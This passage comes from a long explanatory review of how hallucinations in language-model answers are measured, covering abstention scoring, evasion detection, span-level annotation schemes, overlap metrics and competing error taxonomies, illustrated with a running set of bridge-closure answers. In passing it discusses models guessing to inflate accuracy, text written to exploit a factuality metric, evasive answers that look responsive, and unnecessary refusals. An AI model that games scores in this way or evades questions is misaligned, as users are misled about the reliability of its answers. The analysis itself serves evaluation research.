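Core also lowered the scores of normal text, by between 0.4 and 12.1 points. The largest drop was on medical questions, from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the results with human judgments, so it is unclear whether the claims Core removed there were trivial. Their tests show that Core resists text written to exploit the metric, but they don't show whether it chooses the claims a reader would find useful.

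Ordinary answers may contain little padding of this kind. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied Core to claims from several extraction methods, FActScores changed by less than 2% for every method except one, whose score fell by almost 4%.

By default, Core doesn't lower the score of an unresponsive answer either. Both claims in answer A are distinct and informative, so its precision stays at 1.00 unless the evaluator turns on an optional setting that gives irrelevant claims a weight of zero.

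### Scoring abstentions separately

FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions that models answer from memory. An LLM judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, or as unknown if the judge can't decide. This gives two measures of accuracy:

Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

Attempted accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions attempted

F1 combines the two in the usual way. In the results below, the "Wrong" column is what remains after subtracting the correct and unattempted answers, so it may include a few that the judge couldn't settle:

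| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Attempted accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 58.2% | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 64.3% | 59.7 |
| o4 mini | 20.4% | 10.5% | 69.1% | 22.9% | 21.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 49.6% | 24.2 |

For GPT-5, attempted accuracy is 55.7 ÷ (100 − 13.3), or about 64%. F1 is 2 × 55.7 × 64.3 ÷ (55.7 + 64.3), or 59.7.

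Per 1,000 questions, GPT-5 gave 13 fewer correct answers than o3 but about 101 fewer wrong ones. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about an eighth of the benefit from a correct one. Among the small models, accuracy alone ranks o4 mini above GPT-5 mini, although o4 mini was wrong about four times as often.

A guess can never lower plain accuracy, so a model trying to maximize it should always guess. Attempted accuracy has the opposite weakness, since a model could score 100% by answering one easy question and skipping the rest. F1 lies between the two, and a guess raises it if the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For GPT-5, that means guessing whenever the chance is above 30%, a threshold that still seems low for something like medical advice.

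Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing maximizes plain accuracy, yet they use plain accuracy in the overall FACTS Score. Gemini 3 Pro led the December 2025 results with 76.4%. It declined to answer only 1.4% of the questions and got about 22% wrong. In March 2026, Mikhail Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken the lead with 78.93%.

For a long answer, an evaluator could apply the same grades to each part of the query. Answer B gives the correct reason for the closure and doesn't attempt the duration, so its accuracy is 0.50, its attempted accuracy is 1.00 and its F1 is 0.67. Answer C gets the reason right and the duration wrong, so all three figures are 0.50. By contrast, the claim-based F1 was higher for answer C than for answer B. "I don't know" and answer D would still get the same grade, although only "I don't know" makes the lack of an answer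 explicit.

### Evasion that looks like an answer

An evasive answer can be detailed. "The closure followed an inspection of a bridge that has carried two lanes since 1931" is accurate and specific to the Orrin Bridge, and it contains several distinct facts. It would probably score well on specificity ratings, precision and Core. But it omits what the inspectors found and how long the closure lasted.

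RankJudge tests whether LLM judges notice evasive answers. It counts an answer as evasive if it is precise about minor points but vague about the main one, or if it drifts into related material. Either kind of answer looks reasonable to someone skimming it but leaves the user unable to check or act on the central point.

GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about research papers, biomedical studies and company filings. In each pair, one conversation has a single flaw in one turn, which can be any of seven types, including evasion. To get credit, a judge must identify the worse conversation, the faulty turn and the type of flaw. After automatic checks and some human review, 652 pairs remained, 108 of them with an evasive turn.

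Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges and all the conversation pairs on one Elo scale, where a judge has an even chance of judging a pair correctly if both have the same rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, Claude Opus 4.7 got 1510, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came last with 762. Unnecessary refusals and fabricated answers were the easiest flaws to judge, with a median rating of 849. Failing to ask for clarification (1525) and disorganized answers (1475) were the hardest.

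Evasion fell between these groups, so for a typical evasive pair the ratings imply a success rate of at least 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55% to 98% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 2% to 38% for gpt-oss-20b.

Weak judges often labeled other flaws as "evasion". Evasive turns made up about 17% of the flaws, but the most extreme judge applied the label to about 58%, an excess of 41.6 percentage points. The weakest judges almost never reported a failure to ask for clarification and usually missed unnecessary refusals. A judge like this may catch many evasive answers, but its "evasion" label is weak evidence of what went wrong. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used every label at a rate within 2 percentage points of its true share.

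Even the top four judges sometimes called disorganized answers evasive. The two are easy to confuse because the key fact is hard to find in a disorganized answer and missing from an evasive one. To tell them apart, a judge has to read the whole answer and look for that fact.

The results also depended on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge when it wrote them, but seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 did. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third when it was the writer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

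## Marking errors inside a long answer

Judges in RankJudge must name the faulty turn of a conversation. Raters can be more precise by highlighting the faulty words and labeling each highlighted passage, or span. RAGTruth's annotators did this for conflicts with a source and baseless additions. With a wider set of labels, raters can record several kinds of failure in one answer. In answer B, a rater can mark the chemistry as irrelevant and leave the correct sentence about the cables unmarked.

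Omissions are hard to mark because there are no words to highlight. Answer B omits the duration of the closure, so a scheme that covers missing information has to attach the mark for this omission somewhere else.

### Irrelevant, wrong or incomplete

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected marks of this kind to train a model with them. The answers came from T5-large, a small model even then, which received Wikipedia passages with each question. Fifteen crowd workers, chosen from about 70 who took a test, reviewed 3,353 answers. They gave each faulty span one label. If several labels fitted, they had to choose the one highest on this list:

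1. **Irrelevant:** neither an answer nor background that a human-written reference answer also uses.
2. **Repetitive:** repeats something the answer has already said.
3. **Inconsistent fact:** conflicts with the passages.
4. **Unverifiable fact:** appears in none of the passages and isn't common sense.
5. **Incoherent:** ungrammatical, impossible to interpret or out of place.

Workers recorded missing information for the answer as a whole. They pointed to the passage sentences that contained it and classed each one as a missing answer, major background or minor background. If the reference answer for the Orrin Bridge gives only the reason and the duration, answers B and E get these marks:

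| Text | Mark |
|---|---|
| B: Inspectors found corrosion in the cables. | None |
| B: Corrosion of iron is oxidation. | Irrelevant |
| B: Steel is an alloy of iron and carbon. | Irrelevant |
| B as a whole | Missing answer (the duration) |
| E: It was closed from March to October 2019 for cable corrosion | None |
| E: and the repair cost 4 million | Irrelevant |
| E as a whole | Complete |

The invented repair cost gets the same label as a true statement about steel because the instructions tell workers to ignore factual errors in irrelevant text. It would count as an unverifiable fact only if the reference answer also discussed the cost.

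This rule affects the published frequencies. Wu and colleagues merged the five labels into two groups. Irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent text made up 76% of the marked spans, and factual errors the other 24%. Some of the text in the first group may also have been false. T5 also copied heavily from the passages, which tends to produce digressions more than inventions. When asked where the flat iron cut of beef comes from, it added that some restaurants sell the steak more cheaply than other cuts.

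Workers found information missing from 75% of the answers. Of the passage sentences they pointed to, 31% contained a missing answer, 42% major background and 27% minor background.

Two workers marked the same 300 answers. They rarely highlighted exactly the same words, so Wu and colleagues measured agreement on fixed units instead:

| Category | Unit | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
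| Factual error | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

These agreement figures aren't corrected for chance. If both workers used each label about as often as it occurs in the training data, kappa would be roughly 0.66 for the first row and 0.60 for the last. For factual errors it would be at most about 0.8. Fewer than a third of the sentences contained a factual error, so two workers would often agree by chance that a sentence had none.

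Workers agreed more on each of these categories than on which of two answers was better overall. Similarly, a model trained to pick the more complete of two answers was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a model trained to pick the answer people preferred.

Separate categories also make it easier to see when fixing one failure causes another. Wu and colleagues trained T5 with separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. When they removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and scored much higher on completeness, because the model copied large parts of the passages.

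### Marking the question as well as the answer

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, introduced HaluQuestQA. It contains 698 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question has two answers, the one that Reddit users voted highest and one by GPT-4 as of March 2023. The raters were three people for each of seven subjects, all aged 22 to 32 with a university education in that subject. They marked about 1,800 spans of five types:

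- **Question misconception:** a false assumption in the question, such as that all prison food is terrible.
- **Factuality:** a statement that is wrong.
- **Relevance:** text that the answer could lose without getting worse, such as "My wife gets these" in an explanation of migraines.
- **Completeness:** a passage with too little detail, or an answer that leaves something out.
- **References:** an example, analogy or source, which the expert then calls helpful or unhelpful.

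Marking misconceptions shows when the question is part of the problem. Sachdeva and colleagues found misconceptions in about 40% of the questions on technology and economics. A marked reference is not necessarily an error, because the guidelines ask experts to mark helpful references too.

This scheme and the previous one would treat answer E differently. Experts had to explain why a marked statement was false, preferably with a source. Nobody can show that the repair didn't cost 4 million, so experts probably wouldn't mark the figure as a factual error, though they could still mark it as irrelevant.

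Experts could mark an omission on the whole answer. When Sachdeva and colleagues trained a model to find incomplete sentences, they copied these marks to every sentence in the answer. One answer about paying for a house left out some disadvantages of mortgages and of paying in cash, so all eight of its sentences were labeled incomplete. By the same rule, all three sentences of answer B would be labeled incomplete, including the one that gives the correct reason.

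Some marks also seem to be in the wrong category. One expert used a completeness mark to object that artificial ingredients in diet soda don't necessarily harm health, which is an objection to the answer's accuracy.

Sachdeva and colleagues give no count for each error type. The training data for completeness had 509 examples, which would be about 36% of the 1,396 answers if each example is one answer. They also scored answers by the share of sentences, or of references, without each error. Both human and GPT-4 answers scored well on factuality and relevance but poorly on completeness and references. GPT-4 made up web links, and people went off topic.

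They do report how long the marks were:

| Type | Part of a sentence | One sentence | Several sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question misconception | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Factuality | 42% | 45% | 13% |
| Relevance | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Completeness | 36% | 35% | 30% |
| References | 31% | 31% | 38% |

Digressions tend to be longer than factual errors, so a score based on the amount of marked text would give digressions extra weight, much as RAGTruth's character counts give extra weight to long additions.

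The only agreement figures are for which answer the experts preferred overall, and they come from about 15% of the data. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. These figures don't show whether two experts would have marked the same errors.

### Types of factual error

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, look only at facts. Their benchmark accompanies FAVA, a model they trained to find and correct errors. Twenty students, half of them graduate students in language processing, marked 600 answers by ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2, with two students to each answer. They checked the answers against web pages and used six labels. The percentages below are shares of the errors each model made:

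| Type | What it covers | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | One wrong name or date that an editor could replace | 42.7% | 55.7% |
| Relation | A wrong verb, preposition or adjective | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Sentence | A statement that is wrong as a whole | 18.9% | 19.9% |
| Invented | Something that doesn't exist | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| Subjective | An opinion | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| Unverifiable | A factual claim that the evidence doesn't settle | 9.6% | 6.3% |

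ChatGPT's figure for whole sentences is the remainder after subtracting the other figures. The paper's introduction states that errors other than wrong entities make up over 60% of the total, but the detailed results list entity errors at 48.3%, which leaves about 52% for everything else.

At least one error appeared in 59.8% of ChatGPT's answers, 64.9% of Llama 2 70B's and 70.2% of Llama 2 7B's. The models made these errors themselves, although Belikova and Rykov class this benchmark as synthetic. Mishra and colleagues inserted errors on purpose only in FAVA's training data.

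"Three months" in answer C is an entity error, and the repair cost in answer E is unverifiable. Answers A and B would get no error marks because everything in them is true.

The students agreed more on whether a sentence contained an error (kappa 0.751) than on the exact type of error (0.603). Mishra and colleagues considered the exact span too subjective for automatic scoring, so they test detectors on whether a sentence contains an error of a given type. Wu and colleagues also collected precise marks and then used larger units.

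### Where does an error begin and end?

Two raters can agree that the cost in answer E is invented and still highlight different words. One marks "4 million" and the other marks "the repair cost 4 million". Both choices are reasonable, because the number is the invented detail and the longer phrase is the unsupported claim.

Mu-SHROOM, a research contest held in 2025, made differences between raters visible by keeping several raters' separate marks for each answer. It asked participants to find the hallucinated text, while its predecessor required only a yes-or-no label (*HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). Mu-SHROOM covered question answering in 14 languages (*CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). In the earlier contest, five annotators labelled each of 4,000 outputs (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, 2024).

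Belikova and Rykov studied the 154 English test answers, which had 1,665 sets of marks, about eleven per answer. They compared raters in pairs and found 6,280 pairs in which both raters had marked something but their marks differed. In 1,403 of these pairs (22.3%), one rater's marks lay inside the other's and both had marked the same number of separate passages. The two versions of the repair cost would be such a pair.

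A detector's score therefore depends on how a metric treats marks that nearly match. Four measures treat them differently:

- **Exact span F1** counts a predicted span as correct only if it begins and ends exactly where a reference span does.
- **Character F1** counts characters instead. Precision is the share of predicted characters that the reference also marks, and recall is the share of reference characters that the prediction also marks.
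- **Character IoU** (intersection over union) is the number of characters marked by both divided by the number marked by either.
- **Span Coverage F1**, which Belikova and Rykov propose, counts a predicted span as correct if it lies entirely inside a reference span.

The last measure uses two shares:

Prediction coverage = predicted spans inside a reference span ÷ all predicted spans

Reference coverage = reference spans containing a predicted span ÷ all reference spans

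It combines them in the same way as ordinary F1. For the repair cost, the four measures give:

| Prediction | Reference | Exact F1 | Character F1 | IoU | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | the repair cost 4 million | 0 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1 |
| the repair cost 4 million | 4 million | 0 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 | the repair cost 4 million | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1 |

Span Coverage F1 counts a mark as correct if it is narrower than the reference, but not if it is wider. This makes sense when the reference shows the region where the error lies, but less so when it shows the smallest possible error, because a detector that highlights the whole false claim then gets no credit.

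### Scoring one rater against the others

To see how much the choice matters, Belikova and Rykov held out one rater at a time and scored that person's marks as if they came from a detector. They built one reference from the characters that more than half of the remaining raters marked (the majority) and another from the characters that any of them marked (the union).

| Metric | Majority | Union |
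|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Only the reference differs between the two columns, since the held-out marks are the same. Exact F1 falls because the union's boundaries rarely match any one person's. Span Coverage F1 rises because the union covers a wider region, which is more likely to contain the held-out marks. The union combines marks from about ten people, so a single rater who marks a lot of text can widen it and raise everyone else's coverage.

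The majority column also gives a rough idea of what to expect from a detector. Even a person scores only 0.561 on character IoU, so a score near 0.5 is less poor than it looks. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) reports an average IoU of 0.531 for its system. That average covers several languages, and the contest may have built its reference differently, so the system isn't necessarily close to human performance.

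A detector must find every error to get a perfect coverage score, but it doesn't have to show how far any of them extends. Belikova and Rykov tested a prediction that marks one character inside every reference span. It covered 3.1% of the marked text on average and got a Span Coverage F1 of 1.000, compared with 0.057 for character F1 and 0.031 for IoU. They therefore recommend reporting coverage together with a measure of overlap.

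### How well newer models locate errors

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, avoid disputes over where an error begins and ends by inserting the errors themselves. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, has about 42,000 pairs of correct and altered examples in English and Chinese, including records of AI agents at work. For its main test on text, language models changed names, numbers and other details in Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. The benchmark records each change, so the location of every error is known.

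A model under test reads a text and decides whether it contains a hallucination. It can also reply "uncertain", which earns half a point. If it finds an error, it has to quote the wrong words and correct them. An LLM judge then matches the quoted words to the inserted errors. These are the English results for six of the 14 models:

| Model | Accuracy on whole texts | Span F1 | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
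| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 60.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.3% | 42.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 23.7% | 21.1% |

Several of these developers have since released stronger models. The correction rate counts only errors that a model had located, so it overstates how well the models repair text. If recall was close to span F1, Gemini 3.1 Pro found and fixed about 63% of the inserted errors, and GPT-5.4 about 27%.

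The half point for "uncertain" also affects the accuracy column. GPT-5 mini gave that reply to 55.6% of the texts. When it gave a definite answer, it was right about 84% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4, which has the higher accuracy score. The "uncertain" replies probably lowered GPT-5 mini's span F1 as well, since a model that answers "uncertain" when asked whether a text contains an error is unlikely to quote one.

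Low span scores may reflect missing knowledge rather than difficulty drawing boundaries. In the standard test, the models had no source to consult, so they could locate an error only if they knew the correct fact. Models that wrote more accurate descriptions in Chinese were also better at locating errors in Chinese texts, with a correlation of 0.83. Five Qwen3 models detected, located and corrected errors better when given web search results.

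Small changes weren't always the hardest to find. Qiu and colleagues sorted altered texts by whether the changes were obvious, moderate or subtle. Averaged over the models, detection rates were 87.5% for texts with obvious changes, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. The subtle texts may have contained more errors to notice. One example has five slightly wrong details and an invented magazine citation.

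The matching rule affects these scores too. Qiu and colleagues also tried a program that accepted any overlap, even a single character, between the quoted words and the inserted error. Average span F1 was 44.4% with the program and 36.8% with the LLM judge. Switching to a different LLM judge lowered the average by about 5 points. The models' scores under the different methods correlated at 0.97 or more, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages.

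Inserted errors may differ from those models make naturally. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran the same 14 models on 400 texts from benchmarks of natural hallucinations. The models' accuracy on the two kinds of error correlated at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. That comparison appears to cover only judgments of whole texts, so the models best at locating inserted errors may not be the best at locating natural ones.

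## How the category schemes map onto each other

Most benchmarks classify the errors they find, and many use similar names for categories that are rarely equivalent. The differences are easiest to see in the general schemes that other work borrows from.

### Three general schemes

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucinations into factuality errors and faithfulness errors. A factuality error may contradict known facts, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone. It may also be a fabrication that nobody can verify, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". Faithfulness errors come in three kinds:

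- **Instruction inconsistency:** the model does something other than what the user asked.
- **Context inconsistency:** the output departs from text the user supplied, for example by moving the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region to a mountain range.
- **Logical inconsistency:** the output contradicts itself, as when a model works out that 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

Zhang and colleagues divide hallucinations into conflicts with the user's input, conflicts with the model's own earlier text, and conflicts with world knowledge. The 2025 journal version of their survey still uses one label for conflicts with the request and conflicts with the source. It also counts all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting, a rule they chose to have a clear standard, though they acknowledge that others disagree.

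HalluLens (Bang et al.) keeps the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. It treats factual error as a separate problem.

| Checked against | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Instruction inconsistency | Input-conflicting | No clear place |
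| The supplied source | Context inconsistency | Input-conflicting | Intrinsic |
| The model's earlier text | Logical inconsistency | Context-conflicting | No clear place |
| The world | Factual contradiction or fabrication | Fact-conflicting | Factual error, not hallucination |
| The training data | No label | No label | Extrinsic |

"Context" means the user's text in the first scheme and the model's own text in the second. Later papers have mixed up the two meanings. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) lists the input-, context- and fact-conflicting categories but defines a context conflict as output that contradicts information from the user. Under that definition, Answer C, which gets the length of the closure wrong, would fit both the input- and context-conflicting categories.

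*Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) narrows "input-conflicting" to answers that don't address the request. In its example, a user asks how many times the letter "t" occurs in "Artificial Intelligence" and gets a description of the field's branches. Answer A would fit that definition, but answer C would not.

The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality", while HalluLens separates inconsistency with training data from inconsistency with reality.

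### Training data as the reference

Bang and colleagues argue that hallucination, as they define it, can be judged using only the information the model had access to, whereas judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find and sometimes controversial. In their example, a model whose knowledge ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. By the end of 2024 this was false, because Paris had since hosted the Games. They don't call the answer a hallucination, though, because it matches what the model learned.

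The two problems also have different remedies. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while giving it current documents does add knowledge.

The schemes differ most clearly on errors that a model learned from its training data. Huang and colleagues describe training data that repeatedly credits Edison with inventing the light bulb, and they count a model's repetition of the claim as a hallucination, whereas Bang and colleagues would not. HALoGEN, a benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues (2025), also counts such errors as hallucinations, but it separates facts that were probably wrong in the training data from facts that the model probably misremembered and from fabrications.

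Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues assume that it includes Wikipedia and check answers against that. For long answers, they use a claim-checking method much like VeriScore's, with Wikipedia pages in place of a web search. In practice this is a factuality test with a fixed source of evidence. If a model learned a falsehood from some other website, its answer agrees with its training data, yet the test counts it as a hallucination. The test therefore can't distinguish hallucinations from factual errors in the cases where the two differ.

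Another of their tests avoids much of this problem by asking about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The training data is unlikely to describe them, so any description a model gives is almost certainly made up.

Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. This definition suits developers better because they can search their own training data, but even they must rule out support anywhere in what may be trillions of tokens to prove that a statement is a hallucination.

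### The five bridge answers

The table applies the three schemes to the Orrin Bridge, along with ANAH's sentence labels and the span labels that Wu, Hu and colleagues used. Both surveys treat some additions to a supplied text as conflicts with it. For example, Zhang and colleagues gave a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which Japanese temple his mentor had returned to. The model named a temple that the paragraphs never mentioned, and Zhang and colleagues call this error input-conflicting. The table classifies such additions the same way.

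| Answer | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | ANAH | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true, ignores the question | Instruction | Input | None | No hallucination | Irrelevant; missing answer |
| B: reason and chemistry, no duration | Instruction, context | Input | Intrinsic | 1 no hallucination, 2 unverifiable | 2 irrelevant; missing answer |
| C: wrong duration | Context, factual contradiction | Input, fact | Intrinsic | Contradictory | Inconsistent fact |
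| D: generic | Instruction, context | "Ambiguity", not a hallucination | Intrinsic | Unverifiable | Irrelevant; missing answer |
| E: invented cost | Context, fabrication | Input, fact | Intrinsic, extrinsic | Unverifiable | Irrelevant |

The schemes classify answer A differently because they use different reference points. Both surveys and Wu and colleagues compare it with the question, which it doesn't address, while ANAH and HalluLens compare it with the passage, which supports it. The classification of the chemistry in answer B also depends on the reference point. The chemistry is true and presumably supported by the training data, but the passage doesn't support it. If the evaluator had no passage, none of the first three schemes would classify it as false or invented.

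The schemes also differ in the unit of text they label. ANAH labels whole sentences, so it does not mark the correct sentence in answer B as an error, but it labels the single sentence in answer C as contradictory, whereas Wu and colleagues mark only the words "three months". The two surveys define kinds of error but not the unit to label, so whoever applies them has to choose one.

Answer C gets two labels from each survey because its error conflicts with both the passage and real-world facts, and neither survey limits an error to one label. Zhang and colleagues give answer E the same two labels they give C, since their fact-conflicting category includes everything unverifiable. Huang and colleagues distinguish the two answers by separating contradiction from fabrication.

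Wu and colleagues' precedence rule decides answer E's label, much as BEGIN's 2021 rule decided answer C's. HalluLens has no such rule, although its definitions overlap. The repair cost fits both its intrinsic category, which includes content that the input doesn't support, and its extrinsic category, which covers content that the input neither supports nor refutes and that conflicts with the training data.

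### Where unresponsive and generic answers go

| Scheme | Unresponsive answer | Generic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Instruction inconsistency | No separate label |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input-conflicting, or "incompleteness" | "Ambiguity" |
| Bang and colleagues | No label | No label |
| ANAH | No label | No separate label |
| Wu and colleagues | Irrelevant, missing answer | Irrelevant, missing answer |

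Zhang and colleagues don't count several of these failures as hallucinations. Their example of ambiguity is a model that, when asked for the capital of France, replies "The capital of a European country." Their example of incompleteness is a model that promises four steps for changing a tire and gives two. They class "Sorry, I don't know" as under-informative. But KnowHalu counts a very similar reply about France as a hallucination. Both schemes treat the reply as useless, but labeling it differently can change a reported hallucination rate.

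The line between incompleteness and an input conflict is also unclear. Answer A, which addresses neither half of the question, looks like a misunderstanding of the request. Answer B addresses only one half and could be called incomplete instead.

HalluLens has no label for an unresponsive answer, but it counts refusals separately. Its short-question test treats them as failures, because the model should be able to answer. A vague reply such as answer D isn't a refusal, so the LLM judge would have to label it correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and the last two both count as hallucinations.

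### Matching labels across benchmarks

Belikova and Rykov look for corresponding labels across published benchmarks. These benchmarks include FRANK, which covers errors in summaries; TofuEval, which covers summaries of dialogues; and FAVA, the factual-error scheme from Mishra and colleagues.

| Kind of error | Labels in the group |
|---|---|
| Conflict | RAGTruth "conflict", ANAH "contradictory", FaithBench "unwanted intrinsic", FAVA "contradictory", TofuEval "contradiction" |
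| Unsupported addition | RAGTruth "baseless", FActScore "unsupported", FaithBench "unwanted extrinsic", FRANK "out-of-article", TofuEval "extrinsic information", FAVA "invented" and "unverifiable" |
| Wrong detail | FAVA "entity" and "relation"; FRANK "entity", "predicate" and "circumstance" |

They describe the correspondences as many-to-many, because what a label covers depends on the task, the evidence and the instructions to annotators. The bridge answers support this. RAGTruth labels "three months" a conflict, FAVA labels it an entity error, and FActScore labels both it and the repair cost unsupported. The chemistry in answer B is baseless in RAGTruth but benign in FaithBench, which places it outside FaithBench's "unwanted extrinsic" category.

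Converting detailed labels into broad ones is easier than the reverse. RAGTruth's conflicts and baseless additions can be merged into "unsupported", but separating FActScore's unsupported claims into those two types requires rereading them.

The correspondences don't cover answers that ignore the question. FELM and DiaHalu both have a label for irrelevance, but Belikova and Rykov limit their framework to statements that can be true or false, and an answer can ignore the question even if every statement in it is true.

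### A score describes a detector and a benchmark together

If labels don't match, neither do scores based on them. Belikova and Rykov express this as a formula, which in simplified form is:

S(d; B) = average of μ(converted output of d, label in B)

Here d is the detector, B is the benchmark and μ is the benchmark's metric. An evaluator calculates the score as follows:

1. Take an example from the benchmark, with its query, answer, evidence and label.
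2. Run the detector on it.
3. Convert the detector's output into the form the benchmark uses. If the detector marks words and the benchmark labels whole answers, for instance, any marked word might count as "hallucinated".
4. Compare the result with the benchmark's label, using the metric.
5. Average over all the examples.

Only the second step depends solely on the detector. The benchmark supplies the examples, labels and metric, and the conversion depends on both the detector and the benchmark.

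Suppose a detector marks "three months" in answer C and the repair cost in answer E, and nothing else. After conversion, it has flagged C and E. Its accuracy depends on how the benchmark labelled the five answers:

| Benchmark's rule for a faulty answer | Faulty answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a claim that raters can show to be false | C | 4/5 |
| Contains any unsupported claim | B, C, D, E | 3/5 |
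| Fits any of Huang and colleagues' categories | A, B, C, D, E | 2/5 |

The first two rules are roughly the two criteria that Valjakka and colleagues compared. The detector's output is identical in every row.

Belikova and Rykov distinguish errors that models make in ordinary use from errors that researchers provoke or insert. In PsiloQA, for example, models answer questions without the text they need. This produces many unsupported answers, but the mix of errors may differ from that in ordinary use.

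The formula lists what an evaluator has to hold constant, but it doesn't predict how much a score will change. Rankings can stay the same even when the benchmark changes. In HaluCheck, for example, the models that did best on inserted errors generally did best on natural ones too.

### Sorting errors from real conversations

AuthenHallu, the benchmark in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, applies Zhang and colleagues' categories to real use. It contains 400 English conversations from 2023 between people and 25 models, each with two questions and two replies. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies and assigned each of these to one category: 157 were fact-conflicting, 85 input-conflicting and 9 context-conflicting.

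Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and one annotator labelled the other 200 alone. The three annotators agreed moderately on whether a reply contained a hallucination (Fleiss's kappa of 0.591). The paper reports no agreement figure for the category of hallucination.

Some published examples suggest that the category was hard to choose. In one, a user asks whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy that an object gains when lifted to that height. The model answers no, gives the same formula for both energies, and concludes that they differ. The answer contradicts both physics and itself, but the annotators could choose only one category and chose fact-conflicting. They labelled a muddled piece of algebra context-conflicting, although its equations were also wrong.

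Another user asks how to make amphetamines, and the model describes what amphetamine is. The annotators called this input-conflicting because the response doesn't answer the question. Huang and colleagues limit instruction inconsistency to unintended departures from harmless requests, so the response would probably not count as instruction inconsistency under their scheme.

The researchers then gave six open models the hallucinated replies and asked for the category of each. The last row, calculated from the category counts, shows what a program would score by always answering "fact-conflicting". The overall F1 is weighted by how common each category is.

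| Model | Overall F1 | Input | Context | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.9% | 60.1% | 0.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4% | 32.1% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 41.8% | 8.0% | 63.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 40.9% | 50.2% | 21.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.0% | 36.5% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| Always "fact-conflicting" | 48.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |

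Two of the six models did worse than the fixed answer, and Mistral 7B barely beat it. The context column is based on nine replies, so it is weak evidence. Combining models by majority vote didn't help, since the best combination scored 64.8%. Also showing Gemma the earlier exchange lowered its score to 65.1%.

These models are well behind current ones, and stronger models may do better. But without a measure of how often annotators agree on the categories, nobody can tell how much of the remaining error comes from the models and how much from labels that people would also disagree on.

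### What a finer scheme gains and costs

Three broad categories leave a lot of room for disagreement. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower scheme, designed for peer reviews of machine-learning papers. It counts a claim in a review as hallucinated if the paper under review contradicts it or doesn't support it.

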